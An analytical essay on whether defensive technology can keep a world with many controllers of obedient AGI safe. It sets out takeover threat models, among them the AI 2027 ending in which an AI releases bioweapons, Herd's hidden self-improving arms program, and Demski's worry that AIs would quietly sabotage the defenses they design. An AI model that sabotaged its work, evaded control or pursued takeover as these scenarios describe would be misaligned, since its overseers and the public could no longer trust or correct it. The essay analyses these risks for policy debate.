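# Defensive acceleration in a world of many AGI controllers

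## The problem of many AGI controllers and the idea of favoring defense

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Much AGI safety research is about control, or how to make sure that such a system does what people ask and does not pursue its own goals. If this research succeeded, it would produce an obedient AGI, one that reliably follows its operator's instructions, whatever the operator's aims. The operator, who may be a person, a company or a state, is its controller.

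An obedient AGI would not turn on its controller, but it would also carry out the controller's harmful instructions. The same system that helps a hospital run its wards would help an extortionist shut the hospital down, so each new controller is another possible attacker. There is some reason to expect AGI of this kind. Seth Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity at large, and that a system that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that pursues good values by itself.

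Proliferation, the growth in the number of independent controllers, therefore raises the risk even when almost all of them are peaceful. Hypothetically, if each controller independently had a 1 percent chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n controllers. That is about 10 percent with ten controllers, 63 percent with a hundred, and nearly 100 percent with a thousand. Real controllers would watch and imitate one another, so their chances of attacking would not be independent, but adding controllers would still tend to raise the risk.

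If a strong first mover can win outright, as Herd expects, then even a controller who would rather live in peace has a reason to strike early. Waiting is dangerous because someone less scrupulous may move sooner.

One response is to keep the number of controllers very small. Another is to make attacks fail, and whether that can work depends on the resources that attack and defense require.

### Offense, defense and the security dilemma

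The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to stop the attack. A field is offense-dominant when attacking takes fewer resources and defense-dominant when defending does. The concept comes from the study of war between states, and the classic treatment is by the political scientist Robert Jervis.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the absence of a world government. Because no authority can enforce agreements between states, they must protect themselves, and many of the ways they do so make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast, interrupt any trade and cut off any colony. Other countries had to treat it as a threat whatever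 Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that the ships could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but that the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether anyone can tell defensive arms and policies from offensive ones.

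Jervis asks two questions about whether offense or defense has the advantage. The first, which governs arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. To illustrate his mechanism with invented figures, suppose 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense and each side responds at that rate. A rival's extra $100 million leads to a response of $50 million, then one of $25 million, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses grow to $150 million and then $225 million, and the race escalates. The second question, which governs crises, is whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces already in hand. If striking first gives an advantage, even a state that doesn't want conquest may attack out of fear that the other side is about to.

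What leaders believe about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 most European decision makers thought that attack had the advantage and that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender, and the war they fought on that belief caused horrendous loss of life. Jervis writes that if they had known how strong the defense was, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. A defense against AGI-assisted attack would likewise have to be credible as well as effective to reassure anyone.

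Jervis's other variable, whether arms reveal their purpose, is harder to pin down. A line of forts with fixed guns can keep an invader out but cannot occupy his land, so a state that relies on forts threatens few others. Most weapons are less clear. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, since they must wait for enemy planes to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. Where the distinction does hold, peaceful states can recognize one another, and they get some warning when a neighbor starts to buy the tools of attack. Combining the two variables gives the four worlds that Jervis describes:

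| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: the only route to safety threatens others, and striking first pays | A security dilemma remains, but states can probably find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; the choice of arms gives warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

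Obedient AGI itself belongs in the upper row. A system that can find software flaws for its controller to repair can also find flaws to use in a break-in, and an outsider who sees only that a rival has more computing power learns little about how the rival intends to use it. Some of the things that such a system might help build, such as air filters, are much easier to recognize as defensive. The idea of favoring defense depends heavily on that difference.

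Two later papers qualify the case for favoring defense. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) points out that when defense has the advantage, even aggressive states will arm defensively, so states can be safe and still be unable to tell who is friendly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. It finds that welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, falls as offense gains, and rises again when offense has a large advantage. If that result carried over to AGI, a modest shift toward defense from a strongly offense-dominant start could leave everyone worse off before a larger shift made them better off. Because the model has only two states rather than a thousand controllers, it is more a reason for caution about small shifts toward defense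 than a forecast.

Great powers have lived with nuclear weapons without any real defense against them, an apparent exception to the case for favoring defense. Jervis calls this a triumph of deterrence: attack makes no sense because the victim can destroy the attacker in return, which has much the same stabilizing effect as a strong defense. But deterrence requires a victim who knows who attacked and an attacker who has something to lose. Neither is assured when there are many controllers and some are small groups or individuals. An engineered virus, for example, may carry no sign of who released it. Where threats of punishment are unreliable, it becomes more important to stop the attack itself.

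### From differential technology development to d/acc

The wish to win safety by spreading the means of defense is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early case in the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors, and they also developed knowledge of defensive warfare and took it to cities under threat, with the aim of making aggressive war impractical. (Their ideal social order was peaceful but authoritarian, a pairing that comes up again below.)

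The modern version starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. The paper introduced what is now called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Someone who doubts that the world can permanently stop a dangerous technology may still think it possible to have a defense, such as a vaccine, ready before the danger arrives.

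In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what happens if the protection does not arrive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks the reader to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a metal object, a battery and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would eventually fail because others would make the same discovery. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would then destroy cities. Bostrom considers it lucky that real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

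He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

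A world of many AGI controllers with no power above them closely fits this description. If obedient AGI can supply the expertise that an attack now requires, it could make some other technology easy enough to use that it becomes a black ball, even if AGI is not one itself.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Protecting against inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases set up before the invention appears. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says that other considerations must be weighed before drawing policy conclusions. He also allows narrower measures against particular threats, such as having a few closely monitored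 firms supply synthetic DNA so that nobody needs their own machine to make it.

In his argument, a period of vulnerability can also end when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent the dangerous technology from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, as may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable. The case for surveillance and global governance is therefore weaker wherever such protection is affordable, and how often that can happen is an empirical question.

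Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, took up that possibility in November 2023. Silicon Valley was then arguing about "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible, and OpenAI's board had just tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shares much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm but argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He is just as uneasy about the remedies proposed by people who fear AI. Too many plans to save the world, he writes, give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that the group will use it wisely.

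As evidence that others share the unease, Buterin cites nine small social-media polls in which he asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI monopolized by a single body with a decade's head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. The candidates for monopolist included a corporation, a government and a multinational organization. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. Self-selected polls like these are weak evidence of what the public thinks, though Buterin believes the uniform results make up for some of that.

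His alternative is d/acc, for which "defensive acceleration" is the usual expansion. The "d" has four meanings:

- *Defense*: build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack.
- *Decentralization*: prefer protection that people can use without depending on a large central actor.
- *Democracy*: keep decisions about shared risks open to the people who bear them.
- *Differential*: speed up some technologies more than others. Buterin credits this part to the literature on differential technology development.

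Buterin's addition to Bostrom's idea is mainly political. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, calls Buterin's essay a thoughtful account of what it means to take differential technology development seriously. A surveillance state could also pursue this approach by speeding up cameras and detectors, but Buterin wants protection without a ruler. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, explains what goes wrong when defense, decentralization or acceleration is missing. Without an emphasis on defense, decentralized progress leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never steps down. Defense without decentralization can lead to a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret, and where the central authority may itself be the threat. Giving up on acceleration forfeits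 the benefits of technology and rewards whoever cheats.

Buterin's argument does not depend on many powerful AIs keeping one another in check. In his 2023 essay, he worries that such a balance is inherently unstable, partly because recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, may let the strongest system pull away from the rest. Defensive technology has to be judged instead on whether it can make attacks fail even when the attacker's AI is as good as the defender's.

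In this problem, many controllers hold obedient AGI of equal capability, some of them want to attack, and no single power rules the rest. The situation counts as survivable here if attacks either fail or do damage well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Could defenses built with AI make it survivable?

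## The case that defense can keep many controllers safe

Buterin has made the fullest case that defense can keep many controllers safe. He starts with a political argument in *d/acc*, that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies do best where defense is easy. Where defense is hard, he argues, a war of all against all, ending in rule by the strongest, is more likely. If that is right, better defenses would save lives and also help a world of many controllers stay free of a single ruler.

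### Why free societies need easy defense

Buterin's main example is Switzerland. *My techno-optimism* describes it as a country that leaves much power to its provinces, settles major questions by referendum and has a president whom many locals cannot name. He thinks it has survived partly through skilled politics and partly because mountains are hard to invade. Terrain also helped the hill societies of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. Life on the open Mongolian steppe, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, was "conquer or be conquered". He thinks the best terrain allows voluntary trade but makes invasion difficult, and he wants technology that makes the rest of the world more like mountains and rivers.

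These are hand-picked illustrations, and easy defense has also protected tyrants. Medieval castles were hard to take, and the lords who owned them ruled the people outside. *d/acc* acknowledges this and advocates defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not feudal lords. Easy defense may make freedom possible, but it also matters who controls the defenses.

He also argues, without relying on terrain, that groups without a strong center are bad at punishing people. When he advised Gitcoin, a platform that divides money among public projects according to how many people contribute to each, he proposed that participants should also be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, and many of them hated the idea. Even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. Technology that makes attacks fail reduces a society's need to punish. For example, if the internet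 is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to pursue hackers.

If attack is easy, Buterin expects either a catastrophe or a permanent protector, and AI makes him especially afraid of the protector. Even despotic emperors had to depend on local agents and could not watch everyone, so their opponents could regroup far away. AI can interpret surveillance on a scale that human agents never could. Robot soldiers would also remove the check provided by people in the chain of command, who in the past have prevented nuclear wars and let the Berlin Wall open. *My techno-optimism* raises the possibility that a five-person board could keep tight control of a whole country. Obedient AGI would make that easier, because it would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse.

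People who accept a protector usually imagine one they trust. Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that these people instead imagine picking a major government at random and letting it take over everything.

### The symmetry argument

Many people who worry about AI think domination by a single power is hard to avoid, because whoever leads in AI will be able to eliminate everyone else. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, develops that belief in detail. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and builds AI that nobody controls. An AI named Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected, and sends drones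 after the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that in that scenario the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defenses barely improve. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and a world with medicine that good should have other protections too. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors that detect pathogens, lamps that disinfect the air and filters that clean it. He roughly estimates that such measures could stop every known airborne disease from spreading.

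He applies the same reasoning to persuasion. A superhuman persuader would face a person with an AI adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader.

Buterin agrees that many of these defenses are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that anyone who assumes technology fast enough for the attack must let the defenders use it too. This appeal to consistency is a strong reply to a scenario in which only the attacker benefits from the technology, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Both sides could have the same tools and still get different results, because equipping every building on earth may be harder than releasing a virus.

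Buterin concludes that the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else can be changed, calling it "a knob whose position is very much up for debate". Some of the work that would reduce it is ordinary, such as cleaning indoor air and securing the software that keeps people alive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, humanity's only hope is that the leading AI is benevolent. If Buterin is right, people can also reduce the damage that a leading AI that is not benevolent could do.

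Defense can keep many controllers safe even if some fields favor offense. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single offense-dominant field might be enough for a catastrophe. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in reply that strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another. He noted that cannons defeated castles, but it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. However, a stronger defense in one field helps only if it can block the attack. For example, secure software can protect the machines that make pathogens, but it cannot stop a virus already in the air.

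Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He concedes that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, and could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. But he sees no contradiction in his scenario, where the wonderful technologies exist but almost all of them belong to the AIs of two companies that have absorbed or crushed their competitors. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the defenders would have a second-strongest AI, and how far behind the strongest it would be.

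Kokotajlo fears that companies six months behind the frontier would be too far behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, thought six months would be fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. They may be thinking of different attacks. A six-month lead could be decisive in a search for software flaws but matter little in a race to build factories and install filters.

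Buterin told 80,000 Hours that how much a lead matters also depends on how AI improves. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In an invented example, each AI improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, and the leader starts 11 percent ahead. When the leader has improved tenfold, it is about twice as capable as the follower, and when it has improved a hundredfold, it is about twelve times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, which the discoverer uses to find every other improvement first. The symmetry argument would then fail, because the second-strongest AI would no longer be close to the strongest.

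### Three preconditions

Filters and sensors protect nobody if the attacker can switch them off. Buterin says that the defenses he describes, especially those that have to protect whole populations, depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the attacker.
- The attacker cannot hack the defenses of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
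- The attacker does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

Buterin thinks security forces may or may not end up under local control. Some police forces today answer to a strong national command and others do not, and AI may force countries to rebuild their security completely. Governments could all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, or choose locally developed and open-source systems. Buterin says people need to make the right choice, but he gives little reason to expect they will. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, doubts that the AIs of local police forces could resist the AI of a national military. He suggests that a government could instead have several companies supply the AI for different military units.

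Buterin admits he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most cybersecurity experts, because he expects secure software to win in the end.

To address the information problem, he proposes a less uniform media landscape and AI that runs on a person's own device and works only for that person. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult, so he would settle at first for equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

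Having many controllers is not enough to meet these conditions. A thousand cities might each run their own security but buy the systems from one firm. An obedient system follows whoever has final authority over it, so if that is the firm and not the city, one order from the firm could disarm all of them. Cities that run the same software also share its flaws, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the rest.

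The conditions also wouldn't guarantee a defender's survival. Kokotajlo accepts that they could prevent a sudden total victory, but not that they would prevent defeat in a longer war. France might have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. This objection is somewhat weaker when the attacker is one controller among many, without the world's two largest economies behind it. It still applies, because controllers with equally capable AI can have very unequal industrial capacity.

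### Spreading AI capability as a safety measure

If defense becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead, it helps to keep the others close. Buterin therefore treats the wide spread of AI capability as a way to maintain a balance of power. He thinks it is risky to argue against open-weights AI (models that anyone can download and run) by saying that the good side must reach superintelligence first, and he is equally wary of American companies that want to race to beat China. He sees more value in publicly provided AI, partly because the people who run infrastructure would need good AI to deploy defenses quickly.

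Buterin still favors slowing down superintelligence, and he does not want to speed up the most advanced AI even if it is developed openly. As stopgaps, he has proposed liability rules and a means of pausing AI hardware. Kokotajlo agrees with him about open source and about the danger of building a single AI hegemon. Kokotajlo would prefer that AGI development be governed through international coordination, and he thinks one way of doing this would be reasonably likely to work even if offense generally beats defense.

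Spreading capability creates more controllers who might attack. In the earlier example, each controller had a 1 percent chance of attacking per year, so a thousand controllers made a catastrophe nearly certain. If defenses stopped 99 percent of attacks, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent a year, roughly the same as with ten controllers and no defenses. Wider access reduces the risk in this example only if the share of attacks that succeed falls faster than the number of controllers grows.

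Buterin does not estimate either rate. Some defenses improve as more people have good AI, since one controller can find a software flaw and publish the fix for everyone. But releasing an open model can equip new attackers as well as new defenders. Yonathan Arbel, replying under Kokotajlo's post, pointed out that users already strip the safeguards from many open models.

### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

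Buterin wants defensive technology to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Armoring means making people harder to hurt, whoever attacks them, through measures such as clean indoor air or secure software. Hunting means finding dangerous people and stopping them before they act. Its extreme form is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considered.

Buterin gives two reasons not to rely on hunting. First, in a world without a hegemon, nobody has the authority to hunt everywhere, and a state that tried would alarm its rivals, which is another case of Jervis's security dilemma. Second, a central system of surveillance and enforcement is worth capturing, because a powerful AI could turn it against the people it was meant to protect, while an air filter is much less useful to an attacker.

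Kokotajlo says this may be the only item on Buterin's list of policy implications that he disagrees with. He too would rather armor the sheep when there is a choice, but he thinks sometimes there isn't one. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it would not be feasible to issue body armor to everyone. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are trustworthy.

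The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armor, and in 2025 he asked only that armor provide a larger share of defense. They still disagree about how many of the worst attacks are like murder.

Catching murderers works fairly well because most of them kill few people, leave evidence and face a police force much stronger than they are. An engineered epidemic could kill millions before anyone knew that it was deliberate or who had released it. If the attacker is a state, no police force may be able to arrest those responsible. Kokotajlo's comparison works better for small groups inside a working state, which could use its own obedient AGI to find them. A world of many controllers would probably need police to catch such groups, and armor against attacks that police cannot trace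 or punish.

### What changes when the AIs are obedient

Buterin was answering a scenario in which the most powerful AIs obey nobody. In the ending he criticizes, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved the problem of controlling its AI. This is a serious problem for him because most of his defenses require an AI that works for the defender. He proposes that individuals should have AI that is loyal to them, but Kokotajlo replies that in this ending humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The Chinese rival's AI might be nearly as capable as OpenBrain's, but nobody could trust it either.

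Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection under Kokotajlo's post. The defensive technology in this scenario would come from AIs, and all the best AIs would be allies. If a device would hinder their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. More AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

Davidson suggested that OpenBrain could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted this would work. He thought the AIs could make a show of funding many good projects and leave out only those that would stop them, and that people would not agree that the omissions proved anything.

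Obedience removes this difficulty. A defender who tells an obedient AGI to design a pathogen detector gets its honest best effort, and the AIs do not conspire unless their controllers do. Obedience also gives the rival the trustworthy AI that Kokotajlo's concession required. Buterin therefore wins the debate on whether defenders would have any help they could rely on.

A human version of Demski's worry remains, however, because the people who rely on a defense may not control the AI that designed it. A government that buys detectors from a rival has to trust the rival. If two allied powers controlled all the best AI systems, they could withhold a crucial defense or supply one that fails on command. This is a reason for the local control and wide access that Buterin insists on, even in a world where no AI ever disobeys.

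The danger from hostile people is much larger in a world of obedient AGI, where any controller might attack, than in *AI 2027*, where the attacker is a single coalition of AIs. Buterin also considers human attackers. He calls "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk, and *d/acc* calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge. But part of his case applies less well to human attackers. He expects a high chance of partial failure to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, and a person who simply wants destruction has no such position to protect.

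Buterin also doubts that AIs would keep obeying humans. *My techno-optimism* describes humans giving orders to superintelligent machines as an "incredibly unstable equilibrium". He compares it to an adult being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. He also expects civilizations where humans insist on control to lose out to those where humans let AIs take the lead. If he is right, defenses built while AIs obey humans would later have to work against disobedient AIs.

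Buterin examines biological weapons, hacking and persuasion and finds a defense against each, but Demski expects a superintelligence to choose a better method of attack than any people can list in advance. This objection also applies to an obedient superintelligence, which could find such a method for any controller who asked.

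## The case that defense will fail against equal AI

Central to the case against d/acc is Demski's worry that an attacker will use a method nobody has listed. Seth Herd turns this worry into a scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the 2024 essay that predicts AGI will follow orders. He asked readers to convince him he was wrong, and some of their best objections are in the comments.

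### A hidden arms program

Herd imagines that AI improves fairly gradually. The first controller could then prevent proliferation only by a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building AGI. With an AGI not far above human level, this would mean hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then watching the world for new ones. This could fail or set off a nuclear war, so the first controller may not dare to try. AGI then spreads until someone tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.

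The AGI first builds robotic factories that can build more factories, putting them underground or far from Earth if defenders might find them on the surface. It uses their output to make itself more intelligent. It also develops new weapons until it has one that would win without killing more people than its controller will accept, and then it attacks before anyone else does.

Herd argues that the hidden program could bypass the network security that many people hope AGI will provide to prevent such an attack. The program runs on its own machines and makes its own parts, so it has little need to break into other people's computers. Its weapon may not be digital either. Herd's examples begin with drone or missile attacks on rival controllers and their data centers, which would use kinds of weapons that already exist. They go on to faked messages that trigger nuclear launches, asteroids pushed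 off course, and finally making the sun explode, which nobody knows how to do.

One reader raised Buterin's point that the defenders would have AGI too, and added that they would start with far more resources. Herd replied that a ruthless controller would grow faster than decent people, who would hesitate to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production. He also thinks physics favors attack, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it. But he conceded that the real dynamics are more complex and that the outcome is unknown.

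Whether the hidden program catches up depends heavily on how much the defenders restrain their own growth. Suppose, as an invented example, that the program starts with a thousandth of everyone else's industrial capacity and doubles every six months. It catches up in about six and a half years if everyone else doubles every two years, but never if they also double every six months. A program approaching the size of the world's industry would also be very hard to hide. The attacker could win sooner with a weapon that makes industrial capacity matter less, but the scenario then depends on such a weapon existing.

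Another reader doubted that early AGI could improve itself in secret, because it would probably need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to assemble unnoticed, or its own chip factories, which require extreme precision. Herd called this a great point and said his scenario requires AGI that can improve itself with no humans involved, and robots of roughly human ability, which he expected to be commercially available within ten years. He thinks better algorithms will soon make the shortage of chips less of an obstacle. His essay gives no evidence that a program this large could stay hidden long enough. If it could not, the defenders would have a chance to stop it.

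### Why the worst controller may move first

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but an attack that wins outright leaves nobody able to punish it.

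Herd expects the worst of the controllers to attack first and control the future, because people with scruples hold back from risking mass deaths. He writes that "Hide and create a superbrain and a robot army" is not the first thing a good person tells an AGI to do. In *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, his response to Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, he adds that power tends to go to those who want it most and fight for it most viciously. AGI would increase the rewards of a coup, so even a controller that starts as a decent government may not remain one.

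A reader of that response asked whether peace could hold among a hundred AGIs owned by governments, companies and a few rich individuals. In this scenario, any one AGI could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it. Herd thought such a world would be too unstable to last more than a few years. Every controller would want a smarter AGI, if only for protection, and some of the hundred would soon have superintelligence. Even those who preferred peace would have reason to plan weapons. An attacker who disguised the source of a strike could escape retaliation and even provoke two rivals into fighting each other. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* also predicts that broad access to AI that can invent weapons would not stay stable. It contrasts this with historical balances of power, in which would-be oppressors had limited information and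 depended on the people they governed.

The hundred controllers might instead negotiate. One reader expected them to merge their interests, because war is wasteful and some deal is always better for both sides. Herd answered that a controller who cares mainly about the distant future might lose little by fighting, since the winner could take almost everything. Another reader pointed out that every controller would have superhuman advice, so the AGIs would tell them if an attack was likely to end in disaster and cooperation was likely to turn out better. Herd agreed about the advice but was not sure that cooperation would turn out better. Such advice also would not restrain a controller who wanted the disaster.

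The strength of Herd's argument also depends on whether the most ruthless controllers are among the most capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how cheaper training lets more actors build a model of any given ability, but also lets every actor build a better model than before, so the largest investors may keep their lead. If they do, a small violent group would usually face better-equipped opponents. Herd's argument is much stronger when the ruthless controller is a state or a company near the frontier, as it could be after a coup.

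Herd accepts that the nuclear standoff resembles his scenario and that humanity has survived it so far, but only nine countries have taken part. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligence could also survive, though not indefinitely.

One commenter saw a contradiction in the essay. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act by the first controller should win too, and proliferation need never happen. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody enough that decent people put it off. But the discussion changed his forecast, and he now expects the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act before it spreads, even if that is risky. *Pivotal act intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down every other AGI project is flawed, and that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. Herd's solution also requires a group strong enough to stop everyone else,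 which is the kind of power Buterin wants to avoid.

### Attackers choose the field

Herd credits Eli Tyre with a more systematic version of the argument. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which he labels "semi-half baked", Tyre starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that wins with nanotechnology. He asks what makes the example so dangerous, and concludes that a pivotal act is necessary if conflict between powerful AIs settles on a technology that meets two conditions:

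- It favors the attacker, or it favors the more intelligent side.
- Someone can develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly.

To explain what it means to favor intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150. The test is how many extra drones the weaker AI needs to make the fight even. If a few are enough, resources largely decide the contest, whereas intelligence does if it would need a vast number. The condition about cost matters because governments can police what is expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons, for example, strongly favor the attacker, but they are so difficult and expensive to make that the world has been able to limit how many states have them.

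Tyre thinks adverse selection makes a technology that meets both conditions likely to appear. An attacker can choose any possible method, and the defender has to deal with that choice. Even if defense takes fewer resources than attack in most fields, or on average, the attacker will choose the field where defense takes the most. A balance that favors defense also might not last. Phalanxes dominated war until stirrups let mounted knights brace themselves for a charge, and knights dominated until longbows and firearms. Tyre expects new technology to "re-roll the dice" within months once AI is doing the science.

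In a world of equal AIs, a technology that favors the more intelligent side gives neither side an advantage at the start. It would help an attacker only if self-improvement first put that attacker ahead, as Herd's hidden program is meant to do. Without such a lead, the argument depends on a cheap or hard-to-detect technology that favors attack even between equals. The kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky describes is hypothetical. Tyre himself comes close to Buterin's position when he says that, if the conditions do not hold, many relatively trustworthy AIs could defeat the attacks of even the most powerful one, provided it is not too far ahead and the AIs do not collude.

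A reader told Tyre that history contains few weapons that strongly favor attack. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still could not demolish it. German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the First World War, but success in that one theater did not win Germany the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that one-sided conflicts seldom last long enough to be remembered, and that most aggressors want to conquer a country or take its wealth, not annihilate it. Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons. If that is the explanation, a controller who wants something to rule has fewer usable weapons than one who only wants destruction, and adverse selection is most dangerous with the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

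Weapons that favor attack may also be rare because whoever invents one has to fear that others will copy it, and so has a strong incentive to find a defense. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts this but replies that even a temporary advantage can be decisive, because powerful states have used brief advantages to conquer weaker ones. A person who controls an obedient AGI still has an incentive to find a defense, since a copied virus could kill them. But that incentive does not restrain a controller who expects to win before anyone can copy the weapon, or who does not mind dying.

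Some critics conclude that d/acc is unviable because defenders would need an affordable defense against every catastrophic weapon that AI makes cheap, and would need it before the weapon spread. Attackers can also raise the defenders' costs. Releasing two viruses at once may cost little more than releasing one, and someone who cannot get a missile through a shield can send the bomb in a shipping container. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI, makes Demski's point about attacks that nobody can list in advance.

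This is a good reason not to count on defense alone. It does not establish that a cheap, devastating and unstoppable weapon exists, and people who cannot predict a weapon cannot predict what it would cost to stop either. Banning particular weapons is difficult for the same reason. Tyre points out that governments would have to guess what the next generation of AI will discover and hope that all of it is expensive enough to police. He would therefore prevent the development of AIs that can invent such weapons, which would make much more depend on whoever enforces the rule.

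### Attackers who ignore the law

A defensive AI may have less freedom to act than an equally capable attacking AI. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that a defensive AI that obeys its controllers will have to follow the law, because courts can hold those controllers liable. An attacking AI could copy itself onto any server it hacked, hire people with money from hacked accounts, and take resources without permission.

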